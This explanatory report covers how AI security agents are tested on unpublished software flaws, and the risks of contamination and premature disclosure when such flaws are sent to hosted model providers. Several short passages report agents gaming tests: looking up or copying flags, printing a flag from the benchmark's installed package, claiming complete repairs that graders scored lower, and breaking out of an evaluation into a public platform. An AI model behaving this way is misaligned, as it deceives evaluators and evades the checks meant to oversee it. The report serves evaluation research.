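# Testing AI Security Agents on Unpublished Vulnerabilities: Contamination, Disclosure Risk and the Limits of Non-Training API Terms

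## Why unpublished vulnerabilities are used as tests, and how they can leak

An AI security agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer to find, exploit or repair flaws in other programs. Developers and outside researchers test these agents to learn how much they would help attackers and defenders. Some of the most informative tests use unpublished flaws. These tests also carry an unusual risk, because the researcher usually has to send the flaw, or the code that contains it, to the company that hosts the model.

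### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and agents

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability.

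Ferrybox is a hypothetical program that hospitals use to exchange scanned documents. When a scan arrives, Ferrybox reads the length the sender has declared, reserves that much memory and copies in the whole file without checking that it fits. The missing check is the vulnerability. A sender who declares ten bytes and sends ten thousand overwrites whatever lies next in memory. An exploit would be a file crafted so that this overwriting makes the server run the sender's commands. The patch is a line or two of code that compares the lengths and rejects any file longer than declared.

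When the people who maintain Ferrybox release that patch, they will normally publish an advisory telling users what was wrong. The flaw will probably also get an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, an authorised organisation, often the software's supplier, assigns an identifier and publishes a record, ideally as part of the first public disclosure. The flaw is an unpublished vulnerability until an advisory, an exploit or a fix is public.

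A language model on its own only produces text. To attack or repair Ferrybox, it needs a harness, the software that offers it tools, such as a command line, and carries out the actions it requests. Many of the strongest models run only on computers that their developer or a cloud company controls, and researchers reach them through an API (application programming interface). The researcher's machine sends text over the internet, and the provider runs the model on it and returns the model's text. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model requests a tool by returning a block that names the tool and the input for it. The customer's machine then runs the tool and sends back the result. Anthropic also explains that the API keeps no conversation between requests by default, so the customer sends the full history every time.

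Even if Ferrybox and every command run on the researcher's machine, the provider still receives each source file the agent opens and each draft of the exploit. If the agent opens the faulty file at step 10 of a 200-step run and the harness does not trim the history, the next 190 requests all contain it. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the model has to process it in readable form. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) used this setup in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*. They reached the models through hosted APIs and ran the tasks on research machines, and some of their test cases were real vulnerabilities that still had no patch.

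### Why published flaws make poor tests

Testers use unpublished vulnerabilities to avoid contamination, the presence of test material or its answers in a model's training data or in anything the model can look up. A contaminated score no longer measures skill on unseen problems. It would be simpler to take an old flaw from the CVE catalogue, restore the faulty version of the program and ask the agent to break it, but that risks contamination.

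Providers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, so most claims about what it contains are inferences. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reasons that training corpora contain vast amounts of public code and security research, and therefore probably many publicly reproduced CVE examples. A model's output occasionally provides more direct evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that when they asked the Anthropic model to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. By then they had turned to previously undiscovered flaws, largely because known ones made it hard to tell new ability from memory.

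An agent with a network connection can look up answers it hasn't memorised, which can spoil even a test that is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded a write-up of a hacking puzzle and taken the answer from it. Another OpenAI model, o3, was asked to fix an old bug and fetched the newer code that already contained the fix.

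Most of the evidence on the size of the problem comes from capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver typically breaks into a deliberately weak program to recover a secret string, the flag. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran agents on challenges from past competitions and on live competitions, where no solutions were public yet. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because competitions differ in difficulty. Another experiment controlled for difficulty by testing one agent on the same challenges with and without a web search tool. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07% with search. Some of that rise may be legitimate research of the kind human contestants do, but the logs also contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one run,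 the agent installed the benchmark's software package and printed the flag from there.

The rate depends heavily on the set-up. CAISI found a far lower rate on Cybench, another collection of such challenges, where at least 0.3% of logs showed a success through online lookup. The agent that Lee and colleagues modified began every challenge with a web search, which probably explains much of the difference.

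It is harder to measure how often agents rely on memory than how often they look up solutions. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six recent models and checked whether the agent had demonstrably carried out an attack before the flag appeared. Depending on the benchmark, 62 to 87% of the recovered flags met this test. Human reviewers then examined 127 flags that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning and attributed only nine to memory. However, the method is designed to catch remembered flags and can miss remembered solutions, because a model that remembers a solution and carries it out leaves much the same log as one that worked it out.

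Old test cases evidently do not distort every measurement. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), an audit of how models justify their judgements of vulnerable code, added CVEs from after the models' training date and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors. However, the audit counted faults in explanations, and a model can remember that a piece of code is vulnerable and still explain the vulnerability badly.

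An alternative to unpublished vulnerabilities is to use CVEs newer than the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that this assumes nobody released research or an exploit before the CVE appeared. The assumption is false by definition for flaws that attackers were already using. The supply of new cases also depends on the model. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of simulated break-ins, includes 208 public CVEs, of which 136 postdate the cutoff of one model it evaluates and only 11 postdate the cutoff of another.

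An unpublished vulnerability avoids most of this, since there is no advisory to remember and no fix to download, but contamination is still possible. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types and argue that keeping a test set private stops only one of them. They write that a private test built on public documents is contaminated from the start, and that this is endemic in cybersecurity. That objection doesn't apply to a flaw with no public documents, but an agent can still find the answer during the run, for instance in a file that somebody left in the test environment. The pattern may also be familiar even though the flaw is new, as public code is full of unchecked lengths like the one in Ferrybox. Whether such familiarity counts as contamination depends on what the researcher wants to measure. In security it may be most of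 the skill. Carlini and colleagues remark that most humans who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known classes.

Carlini and colleagues say they can be certain that their bugs were absent from the training data, because the model itself found them and they were not previously known to exist. Heldt and colleagues are more cautious about their own cases, noting that the absence of a public solution proves nothing about the training data. Their caution seems right for any flaw that a person already knew about, because the researcher may have discussed it by email or with another AI service months before the test.

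### Contamination and premature disclosure

The secrecy that makes the Ferrybox flaw a good test also gives the researcher something to lose, in two quite separate ways.

If the conversation with the model enters the provider's training data, a later model may know the answer, making the researcher's next round of measurements less reliable. The test itself would then have caused contamination. Sending Ferrybox to today's model does not alter that model, so the contamination can appear only in a model trained afterwards. This harms researchers and anyone who relies on their scores, though the harm may take many months to appear.

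Premature disclosure happens when anyone outside the agreed circle learns of a flaw before a fix is available. Here the hospitals bear the harm. It can happen without a new model, since one hostile reader is enough, and the attack can follow the same day. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview, given only the CVE identifier of a patched Linux flaw and a reference to the relevant code change, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This took under a day and cost under $2,000. The log of a successful Ferrybox test would give an attacker a better start, since it would contain the finished exploit.

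A safeguard against one of these harms may not protect against the other. Suppose the researcher chooses a provider whose contract has a non-training term, a promise not to train on customers' prompts and outputs. If the provider keeps its word, none of its future models will learn about Ferrybox from this test. But the provider may still store a copy of the conversation, and a dishonest employee who opens it the same day would have a working attack on hospitals.

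Suppose instead that the researcher reports the flaw at once and the maintainers release a patch within a week. Hospitals that install the patch are safe from this attack, even if someone has read the logs. But the patch and the advisory are public, so the next generation of models may well be trained on them, and any agent with a search tool can already find them. The patch does more for users than any other measure, but publishing it makes Ferrybox unusable as a test case.

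The harms can also combine if a provider trains on the conversation and releases the new model while Ferrybox still has no patch. Any customer who asked the right question might then extract the flaw. This is a less pressing worry than a person reading the log, because it requires a slow patch and a fast release.

### The path of the flaw

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later. CERT/CC describes it as a process of repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" Testing on a hosted model adds people the researcher never consciously decided to tell.

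Information about the Ferrybox flaw starts on the researcher's machine, in notes, source code and perhaps a first exploit. Colleagues with access to the same storage, whoever runs the backups and anyone who breaks in can read it there. The harness usually runs on this machine too and keeps its own record of the session. If it also sends error reports or usage data to its maker, the maker's staff can see the flaw too.

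The text may next go to a company other than the model's developer, because some customers buy access through a reseller or through a routing service that forwards each request to one of several providers. Such a service generally handles the text in readable form under its own terms, and its staff could read it. A researcher who has read only the developer's privacy policy has not yet checked those terms.

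Then the text reaches the model provider. Automated filters may scan it for misuse, and the provider may keep an abuse-monitoring log, a stored copy of prompts and outputs that it holds for a set time. Authorised employees or contractors could read flagged conversations, as could an intruder or a court that orders the provider to hand them over. A request to write an exploit resembles the misuse the filters are designed to detect, so reviewers may be more likely to see an honest researcher's session than ordinary traffic. If the agent finds a previously unknown flaw, the provider's log can contain a description of it before the researcher has read it.

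The conversation could pass from the log or a separate store into training data if the terms allow it or somebody makes a mistake. The engineers who prepare the data might see it. The larger group of people who later use the resulting model might also learn what it contained, although a single conversation may leave no trace they could recover.

An unpublished vulnerability can also leak through the agent's own network connections. A search for the name of a Ferrybox function together with "buffer overflow" reveals a good deal to the search company, and an agent that can upload files can publish them. Heldt and colleagues recount that agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Carlini and colleagues ran the program under test in a container cut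 off from the internet, which prevents such leaks for as long as the isolation holds. With a hosted model, though, the researcher must leave the connection to the provider open.

The researcher eventually reports the flaw, deliberately sharing it with more people. CERT/CC lists the maker of the faulty component, other vendors that build it into their products, coordinators and vulnerability databases, and finally the public. Large-scale testing can add more readers, as when Carlini and colleagues hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them on. Any of these people might paste the report into their own AI assistant, which would send it to an AI provider again, under terms the original researcher has never seen.

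The paper is published last, normally after a disclosure window has given the maintainers time to produce a fix. Attackers looking for hospitals that have not yet updated read it, and automated crawlers collect its text for training. Other scientists need the program, the exploit and the logs to repeat the experiment, but Heldt and colleagues observe that publishing tasks and solutions can expose future models to the answers.

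## How the tests are built and how many vulnerabilities they expose

A researcher who holds unpublished vulnerabilities has to decide how many to use in a test and how many AI providers to send them to. Using more vulnerabilities makes the score more precise, and using more providers lets the researcher compare more models, but sending each vulnerability to each provider adds to the risk of a leak. Test cases that are already public, or that put no user at risk, can replace some of the unpublished vulnerabilities.

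### Five nonpublic environments

Heldt and colleagues used five software environments, each with a target program, a setup for running it and a set of tests. Four contain flaws they had investigated themselves, including the unpatched ones they had reported privately. The fifth is a protocol variant they constructed, so it doesn't expose a flaw in anyone's real software.

The researchers designed the tasks in pairs, with both tasks in a pair built around the same flaw. In the attack task the agent has to submit a working exploit, and in the repair task it has to submit a patch. If Ferrybox had been one of the environments, an attacking agent would have needed to craft the malicious scan, and a repairing agent to add the missing length check without stopping hospitals from exchanging ordinary documents. The researchers wrote programs to test each submission, rather than using a language model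 as a judge, and the programs gave scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The programs are deterministic, so the same submission always gets the same score.

Independent grading matters because agents overstate their success. Among the nonpublic repair records with a known score, the agent claimed a complete repair in 12, and nine of those earned less than full credit. Grading can also be wrong. In a replay of 41 checks from one task, seven passed a version of the program that the researchers had deliberately made nonfunctional. A program that does nothing can't be exploited, so a check that only looks for a failed attack will accept it. A separate control rejected the nonfunctional version.

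The researchers tested seven agent systems, allowing up to three hours per task. In some runs the agent received only the instructions, while in others it also received hints about where to look in the source code. The researchers kept 254 of 288 task records: 80 attacks, 97 repairs and 77 runs that asked for both. They excluded the other 34 because of how the runs ended, regardless of score. The separate attack and repair runs yielded 68 comparisons, each between one system's attack and repair scores for the same environment and with the same amount of information.

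| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. No system earned any credit for a repair in C or D0 in these comparisons. Hints about the location raised repair scores by 0.111 in A and B and by 0.188 in D1, but made no difference in C or D0.

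The average difference across the five environments is −0.164, which favors attackers, but it shrinks to about −0.075 without D1. The two scores also measure different things, since half credit for an exploit isn't equivalent to half credit for a patch. Heldt and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a calibrated advantage in capability. There are also large differences between models that the averages don't show.

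### Repairs that stop only one exploit

A patch can stop the exploit the grader tries but leave the program open to another. Suppose an agent repaired Ferrybox by rejecting every scan that declares fewer than 100 bytes. The original attack, which declares ten bytes, would fail, but one that declared 200 bytes and sent ten thousand would still succeed.

Heldt and colleagues looked for such cases in what they call test intervals, periods of a defending agent's work in which the software didn't change between one test and the next. They took 524 intervals in which the original exploit had failed and at least one other had been tried. In 92 of them, about 18%, another exploit succeeded. The intervals include half-finished work and many come from the same sessions, so this figure isn't the failure rate of finished patches. Some of the remaining 432 intervals may also have been vulnerable to exploits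 that nobody tried.

In a related experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read the defender's patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had moved first and changed the code. However, the attacker also won whenever the patch failed to build or broke the program's normal functions, so it could win without a successful attack. The researchers reviewed the patch's status in detail for only five rounds.

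This more thorough testing also exposes more secret information to the provider. A single attack run on Ferrybox might leave one exploit in the provider's logs, while a long contest between two agents could leave several exploits, along with each failed patch and an explanation of why it failed.

### The comparison with disclosed vulnerabilities

Heldt and colleagues also ran three agent systems on 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. All were memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program reads or writes memory), like the one in Ferrybox. Each system exploited between 161 and 201 of them and repaired between 120 and 178. On a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair succeeded more often than exploitation in both environments.

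These success rates are far higher than the scores in the nonpublic environments, but the study can't establish that contamination caused the gap. The public cases were graded pass or fail, while the nonpublic ones allowed partial credit. The agent systems also differed, and in the public cases both attacker and defender received a diagnostic report of the crash. The authors say they cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of task difficulty, choice of system and scoring. The nonpublic tasks therefore indicate how agents perform when no solution is public, but not how much memorization inflates scores on public flaws.

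The authors also acknowledge that they chose software in their own areas of expertise, where they could verify the flaws and the repairs. This makes the grading more trustworthy but the sample less representative. They can't give exact rules for when they stopped collecting runs, so the stopping point may have affected the result.

The seven systems tested on the secret flaws used models from six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese companies. With five environments and two levels of information, each system could have up to ten comparisons. Every system has at least nine, so each must have worked on all five environments. Models from all six developers therefore processed material from every real flaw in the collection.

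Heldt and colleagues don't give the data-use terms for any of these models, including whether a non-training term applied. They also don't say how long anyone stored the prompts or which companies operated the hosted APIs. Some of the models are open-weight, so anyone can host them, and the companies that received the flaws may not be the six developers. Readers therefore can't estimate the risk the researchers took, although these omissions aren't evidence that a flaw leaked.

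### Published flaws newer than the model

The simplest substitute for an unpublished vulnerability is one published after the model's training cutoff. It is a real flaw in real software, and testing with it reveals nothing that attackers couldn't already read.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, collected 14 flaws in web software with CVE dates from February to May 2024, all after the stated training cutoff of the GPT-4 model they tested. They called these flaws "zero-day", a term for vulnerabilities that defenders don't yet know about, although all 14 were public. The researchers gave the agents no description of the flaws and checked that the agents didn't look them up. The best system exploited 42% within five attempts. The model is now out of date, and the test no longer works for newer ones, because any model trained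 in 2025 could have learned from all 14 advisories.

Happe and Cito object to selecting vulnerabilities by CVE date because details may already be circulating by then. Suppose the Ferrybox maintainers put their fix in a public code repository on 1 March and the CVE record follows on 20 April. A model with a cutoff of 31 March may have trained on the fix, yet a researcher using the CVE date will count the flaw as unseen. Happe and Cito also object that the method leaves out old techniques. Company networks are full of outdated protocols and services, so a test limited to recent flaws omits part of what an attacker would use.

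A wide margin after the cutoff reduces the problem of early circulation, because a model's training data is unlikely to include discussion of a flaw in code released a year later. For one of its checks, *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that sort real vulnerabilities from false alarms, used five open-source projects in which both the vulnerable version and the fix came 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent still scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that combines how many real flaws it kept with how many false alarms it let through. But researchers who require such a margin have to wait for suitable cases and will have few to test.

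*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested several models on flaws in operating-system kernels and found only three distinct CVEs that came after a model's cutoff. The paper does not calculate a success rate for newer flaws, because it would have counted the same three repeatedly.

When there are enough cases on both sides of the cutoff to compare, success rates can be similar. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent without internet access tried to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. In one configuration, it reproduced 48.3% of the flaws disclosed before the cutoff and 45.2% of those disclosed after it. With more reasoning, the rates were 58.6% and 52.4%. *Patch-to-PoC* concludes that the cutoff made little difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use public flaws for testing, but such comparisons have little statistical power. Even with 50 flaws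 on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points, so an effect of memory two or three times as large as the observed gap could easily go undetected.

### Flaws planted in real programs

Researchers can also insert a flaw into a real program. Nobody uses the altered copy, so attackers have no target if the flaw leaks. This removes almost all the risk of premature disclosure, and only the risk of contamination remains.

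ZeroDayBench, which Lau and colleagues released in March 2026, is a small benchmark of this type. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 22 tasks with flaws inserted into real codebases, covering 15 types of weakness and six programming languages. The agent can receive any of five levels of information about the flaw, so the same task can test anything from discovering a flaw to repairing a known one. Its scores for the models of early 2026 are already out of date, but the design remains useful because the inserted flaws can be new without being dangerous. With only 22 tasks, though, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 21 percentage points.

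Flaws invented for a test may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by reintroducing real historical flaws into newer versions of the same projects. If Ferrybox had fixed a similar missing check in 2021, they would reverse that patch so that it removed the check. They would then reintroduce the flaw by applying the reversed patch to the newest version of Ferrybox in which it still worked. Next, they would rename variables, rearrange loops and restructure the surrounding code until the 2021 patch no longer fitted. Finally, they would write a correct reference patch by hand.

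This method produced 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws, used 63 flaws that security experts wrote by hand, 40 of them in C. Shen and colleagues consider that approach too expensive to scale up, though their own also takes considerable manual work. They kept only flaws whose original fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, because agents tend to patch wherever the program crashed. PatchBench is therefore probably harder than a random sample of bugs.

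Tests that plant flaws in public software have a weakness that tests using secret flaws don't, because the clean version is public. An agent with network access could download it and compare the two copies line by line. A model might also have memorized the clean code well enough to detect the change. Shen and colleagues disabled web search and external browsing, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. Neither measure removes memorized code, although the rewriting in PatchBench should make a direct comparison from memory harder.

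Planted flaws can also become contaminated. Shen and colleagues released their benchmark publicly, so future models may train on it. CWE-bench is a compromise, with 100 public tasks that anyone can inspect and 150 private ones. Eleven agents had to find and repair the flaws without being told what they were. Their success rates on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points. A small gap was to be expected, because both sets were new when the agents first attempted them. A larger gap in later models might mean that the public set has been contaminated.

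Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that the private flaws "cannot appear in training data". The claim was reasonable for the models they tested, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for later ones. Each agent made four attempts at each private task using its model provider's API, so providers received material from private tasks in 6,600 attempts. Whether those tasks stay out of future training data depends on the providers. If the tasks are used for training, the developers lose a test set, but no hospital is exposed to an attack.

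### Rewritten code

Another option is to keep a public flaw and change the code around it. Happe and Cito recommend a mild version, giving each copy of a test its own usernames, hostnames, passwords and file paths. This stops an agent from using a memorised password, but not from using what it remembers about how the attack works.

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 72 published vulnerabilities in open-source AI agents. For 20 of these, they renamed functions, classes and local variables, deleted the comments, and moved the relevant file elsewhere in the project. They confirmed that each altered program still ran and that the known exploit still worked. Then they asked their agent three times for each version to find the path by which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation.

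The agent found the correct path in 71.7% of runs on the original code and 68.3% on the altered code. Across the 60 pairs of runs, it succeeded on both versions in 39, on neither in 15, only on the original in four and only on the altered code in two. The difference is therefore two runs, which chance could easily produce. This suggests that the agent didn't rely much on names, comments or file locations in these 20 cases. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their evaluation is free of contamination. They didn't test larger structural changes, and they accept that memorised patterns or exploit strategies may still have helped.

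Larger changes reduce success, but it's difficult to say why. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 puzzles written in Python and generated 24 versions of each, all solvable by the same method. Renaming things or adding one type of useless code made little difference. Scores fell to 64.0% when the researchers combined unnecessary loops, conditions, functions and comments, and to 55.7% when they also renamed the identifiers. A tool that encrypts text and compresses the program lowered scores to 28.4%. The researchers found that the heavier changes demanded more sophisticated use of tools, and an agent that had never seen the original puzzle would face the same extra work.

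*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes that programmers routinely make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing a series of conditions with a table, could protect software from attacking agents. With these changes, average success across nine combinations of model and harness fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. In one example, the agent found a flaw in one version of a networking library but missed the same flaw in the next version. The two versions behaved identically, but in the later one a programmer had moved one of two related function calls to another file.

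The agents may have known the original code and lost that advantage when it changed, or a flaw scattered across several files may be harder for anyone to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the original programs were public. A researcher could apply the same rewriting to flaws the model can't have seen and check whether success falls by as much, but that would still require unpublished vulnerabilities.

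Rewriting is therefore most informative when the results change little, as in AgentXploit. A large drop is ambiguous, and even with a small drop, the model may have recognised the flaw despite the rewriting. Rewriting also makes the test less realistic, because heavily disguised code does not look like code a maintainer would write. But the researcher sends the provider only a flaw that is already public.

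### Flaws that appear during the test

The substitutes limit how many unpublished vulnerabilities a researcher chooses to send, but a capable agent may find others. Building and running *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in Android applications, uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. By publication, maintainers had confirmed 12 of them and patched seven. Liang and colleagues also report eight findings outside their list of known targets.

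Even a researcher who tests only on public flaws should therefore decide in advance who will report new ones, and should keep the logs confidential until someone has checked them. The same applies to tests with planted flaws, because the program around them is real and may contain unplanted ones.

### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often an agent can exploit flaws of a certain kind. If the flaws are independent random draws from that kind, the usual formula for the number required is

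n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the true success rate, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The researcher doesn't know p beforehand, so the prudent assumption is 0.5, which gives the largest n. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 96 flaws, and a margin of 20 points requires about 24. Halving the margin quadruples the number of flaws required.

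The risk of a leak grows with the same number. Let q be the chance that one flaw leaks through one provider. If leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one leak among n flaws sent to k providers is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × k)

Nobody has published a measured value for q. The following table assumes 0.1%, purely as an illustration.

| Flaws | Margin of error | One provider | Two providers | Six providers |
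|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 96 | ±10 points | 9% | 17% | 44% |

A precise test across six providers would have a 44% chance of leaking at least one flaw, compared with 5% for a rough test across two. If the leak rate q were 0.01%, these chances would be about 6% and 0.5%. If it were 1%, they would be almost 100% and 38%. The absolute figures are therefore unreliable, but the smaller test is safer at any leak rate. The study by Heldt and colleagues has 24 combinations if each of the four real environments counts as one flaw and each of the six developers as one provider, which gives a chance of about 2% at the assumed rate.

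The independence assumption is doubtful. An intruder who breaks into a provider's log store could take all 96 flaws at once, and a dishonest reviewer might read several sessions. At the opposite extreme, each provider would have a 0.1% chance of leaking everything it received and would otherwise leak nothing. The chance of any leak across six providers would then be only 0.6%, but a leak would expose every flaw in the test. The expected number of leaked flaws is practically the same in both cases, a little under 0.6. Assuming independence may therefore overstate the chance of a leak and understate its severity.

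The sample-size formula also underestimates how many vulnerabilities a test needs, because flaws from the same project tend to resemble each other. Ten from one program therefore provide less information than ten from ten programs. The 209 disclosed vulnerabilities came from 46 code repositories. When Heldt and colleagues allowed for this, the interval around the difference between repair and attack for one system widened from about 17 percentage points to 31. By that measure, the 209 flaws gave only as much precision as about 60 independent ones. A researcher who has 24 secret flaws to use should spread them over as many projects as possible.

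### Getting more from fewer secrets

One verified success is enough to show that an agent can exploit unpublished vulnerabilities at all, so testing for that ability doesn't require 96 flaws. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least once in 24 independent attempts more than 99% of the time. If it fails all 24, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 12%.

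Comparing two models also exposes fewer flaws when both receive the same set. If a researcher gives 24 flaws to one provider and 24 different flaws to the other, and success rates are around one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. If both models attempt the same 24 flaws and disagree on a fifth of them, the margin is about 18 points. Either plan sends out 48 copies in total, but the shared set puts half as many flaws at risk and gives a more precise estimate. However, each shared flaw can leak through either of two providers.

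It also makes sense to find the faults in the test before using unpublished vulnerabilities in it. Heldt and colleagues excluded 34 runs, at least 11 of which had failed because of the infrastructure. In a later experiment with 50 planned runs, they lost two results to errors in the test suite and had no score for three more. A failed run can still send the provider everything the agent read before the failure, so the researcher may take on the full disclosure risk and learn nothing. Public and planted flaws work well for checking the harness, the graders and the time limits.

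Public vulnerabilities can also help researchers decide which models to test on unpublished ones. A model that cannot exploit old, well-documented flaws is unlikely to succeed on new ones, so there is little reason to send unpublished flaws to its provider. A researcher might test ten models on public flaws, keep the four that do well, and compare those on planted flaws that no model has seen. The researcher would then test only the best two on a small set of unpublished vulnerabilities, preferably ones for which the software's maintainers already have a patch close to release.

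## What providers promise about training

A non-training term is the main safeguard against an unpublished vulnerability entering a provider's training data. It covers only some accounts, and a researcher can lose its protection by signing in the wrong way or clicking a feedback button.

### How evaluators came to ask for the promise

Early testers of commercial models usually had no promise that providers wouldn't train on their data. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that most API providers reserved the option to train on whatever customers sent them. Even a new test set was therefore reliably unseen only until its first use. The provider couldn't easily exclude it from training, because it had no way to recognise an unpublished test in its ordinary traffic.

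Jacovi and colleagues urged evaluators to refuse to test any model whose provider offered no way to exclude data from training. They hoped this would put pressure on providers, who want their models to appear in published comparisons. They advised anyone who had to test anyway to use material they could easily replace, such as synthetic variants of the real test. They also proposed that evaluators assume a provider is training on the data if it could be, and that they be equally suspicious of any model built from a contaminated one, for example by training on its outputs.

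The proposal depends on everyone involved wanting clean test data. That is a reasonable assumption about contamination, because providers benefit from credible scores, but not about premature disclosure.

From 1 March 2023, OpenAI by default excluded data sent through its API from training, but not conversations on the ChatGPT website. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) used this difference to estimate how much test data researchers had exposed. It found 212 relevant papers that had run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. In 90 of these, about 42%, the researchers had used the website. Together they had given OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including almost all of the data in more than half of those datasets. Use of the website fell quickly once the models were available through the API, but some researchers continued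 until September 2023, often because the website was free. Users could opt out of training, but the paper found no sign that any of the researchers had done so.

These figures measure what OpenAI was allowed to train on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it OpenAI used. Balloccu and colleagues counted API use as safe because OpenAI's policy excluded it from training, so their survey doesn't test whether OpenAI followed that policy. The survey also probably missed some exposure, because researchers rarely report the trial runs they use to develop prompts, and some never publish their work.

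Researchers had written some of the exposed datasets themselves and never released them. Balloccu and colleagues consider these leaks more severe, because OpenAI may have become the only organisation besides those researchers to hold the data. Sending an unpublished vulnerability to a single provider carries the same risk. Any developer's models may have learned from a public benchmark, but a secret test that only one company has received can benefit only that company's later models, which would distort any comparison with its competitors.

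### What security researchers report

Heldt and colleagues, who sent unpatched flaws to hosted models, address premature disclosure in their ethics section. They withhold the target programs, exploit instructions, patches and agents' logs from the public. But the section doesn't discuss the providers, who had already received much of this material during the tests.

The paper gives the exact version of each harness, including Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, but not the type of account used with it. Both tools can run under either business or consumer terms. Heldt and colleagues write that they used hosted APIs, which suggests business terms for those two companies. The researchers also used language models to classify weaknesses and review selected logs. If those models were hosted too, a provider may have received details of the flaws a second time. A researcher who relies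 on a non-training term needs it to cover these uses as well as the test itself.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the private tasks that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran through providers' APIs also count as compromised unless each provider has excluded them from training.

Balloccu and colleagues recommend reading the provider's current data policy before the first test and reporting any leak. If the test uses an unpublished vulnerability, the methods section could also name the company that received the prompts, the product and account type, the date of the terms, and whether data sharing was on. These details would take two or three sentences and reveal nothing about the vulnerability.

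### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise that, by default, they will not train on paying business customers' content. OpenAI's current API documentation lists "No" under training for every endpoint (an address at which the API offers a function). Anthropic's page for business customers is *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's rules for developers are in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 23 March. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, confirms in its *Gemini API Terms of Service* record that this version was still current in October.

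| Service | Training by default | Main exceptions | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | No | Customer opts in to sharing | Undated; refers to a shutdown in September 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Codex, individual accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Feedback may still enter training after an opt-out | Undated |
| Anthropic API and other commercial products | No | Feedback, bug reports, partner programme or other opt-in | Main terms 17 June 2025 |
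| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, unless the user opts out | Feedback and flagged content may still enter training after an opt-out | Undated |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Feedback falls under separate terms | 23 March 2026 |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes | No training in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the UK | 23 March 2026 |

Customers can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the cloud company manages the computers that run it. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the prompts and outputs there. The cloud company receives them instead, so the researcher needs a promise about training from Amazon or Google in the cloud contract. Anthropic makes an exception for "covered models", which it has designated for special retention rules. It may keep and review traffic to these models even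 when a cloud company hosts them.

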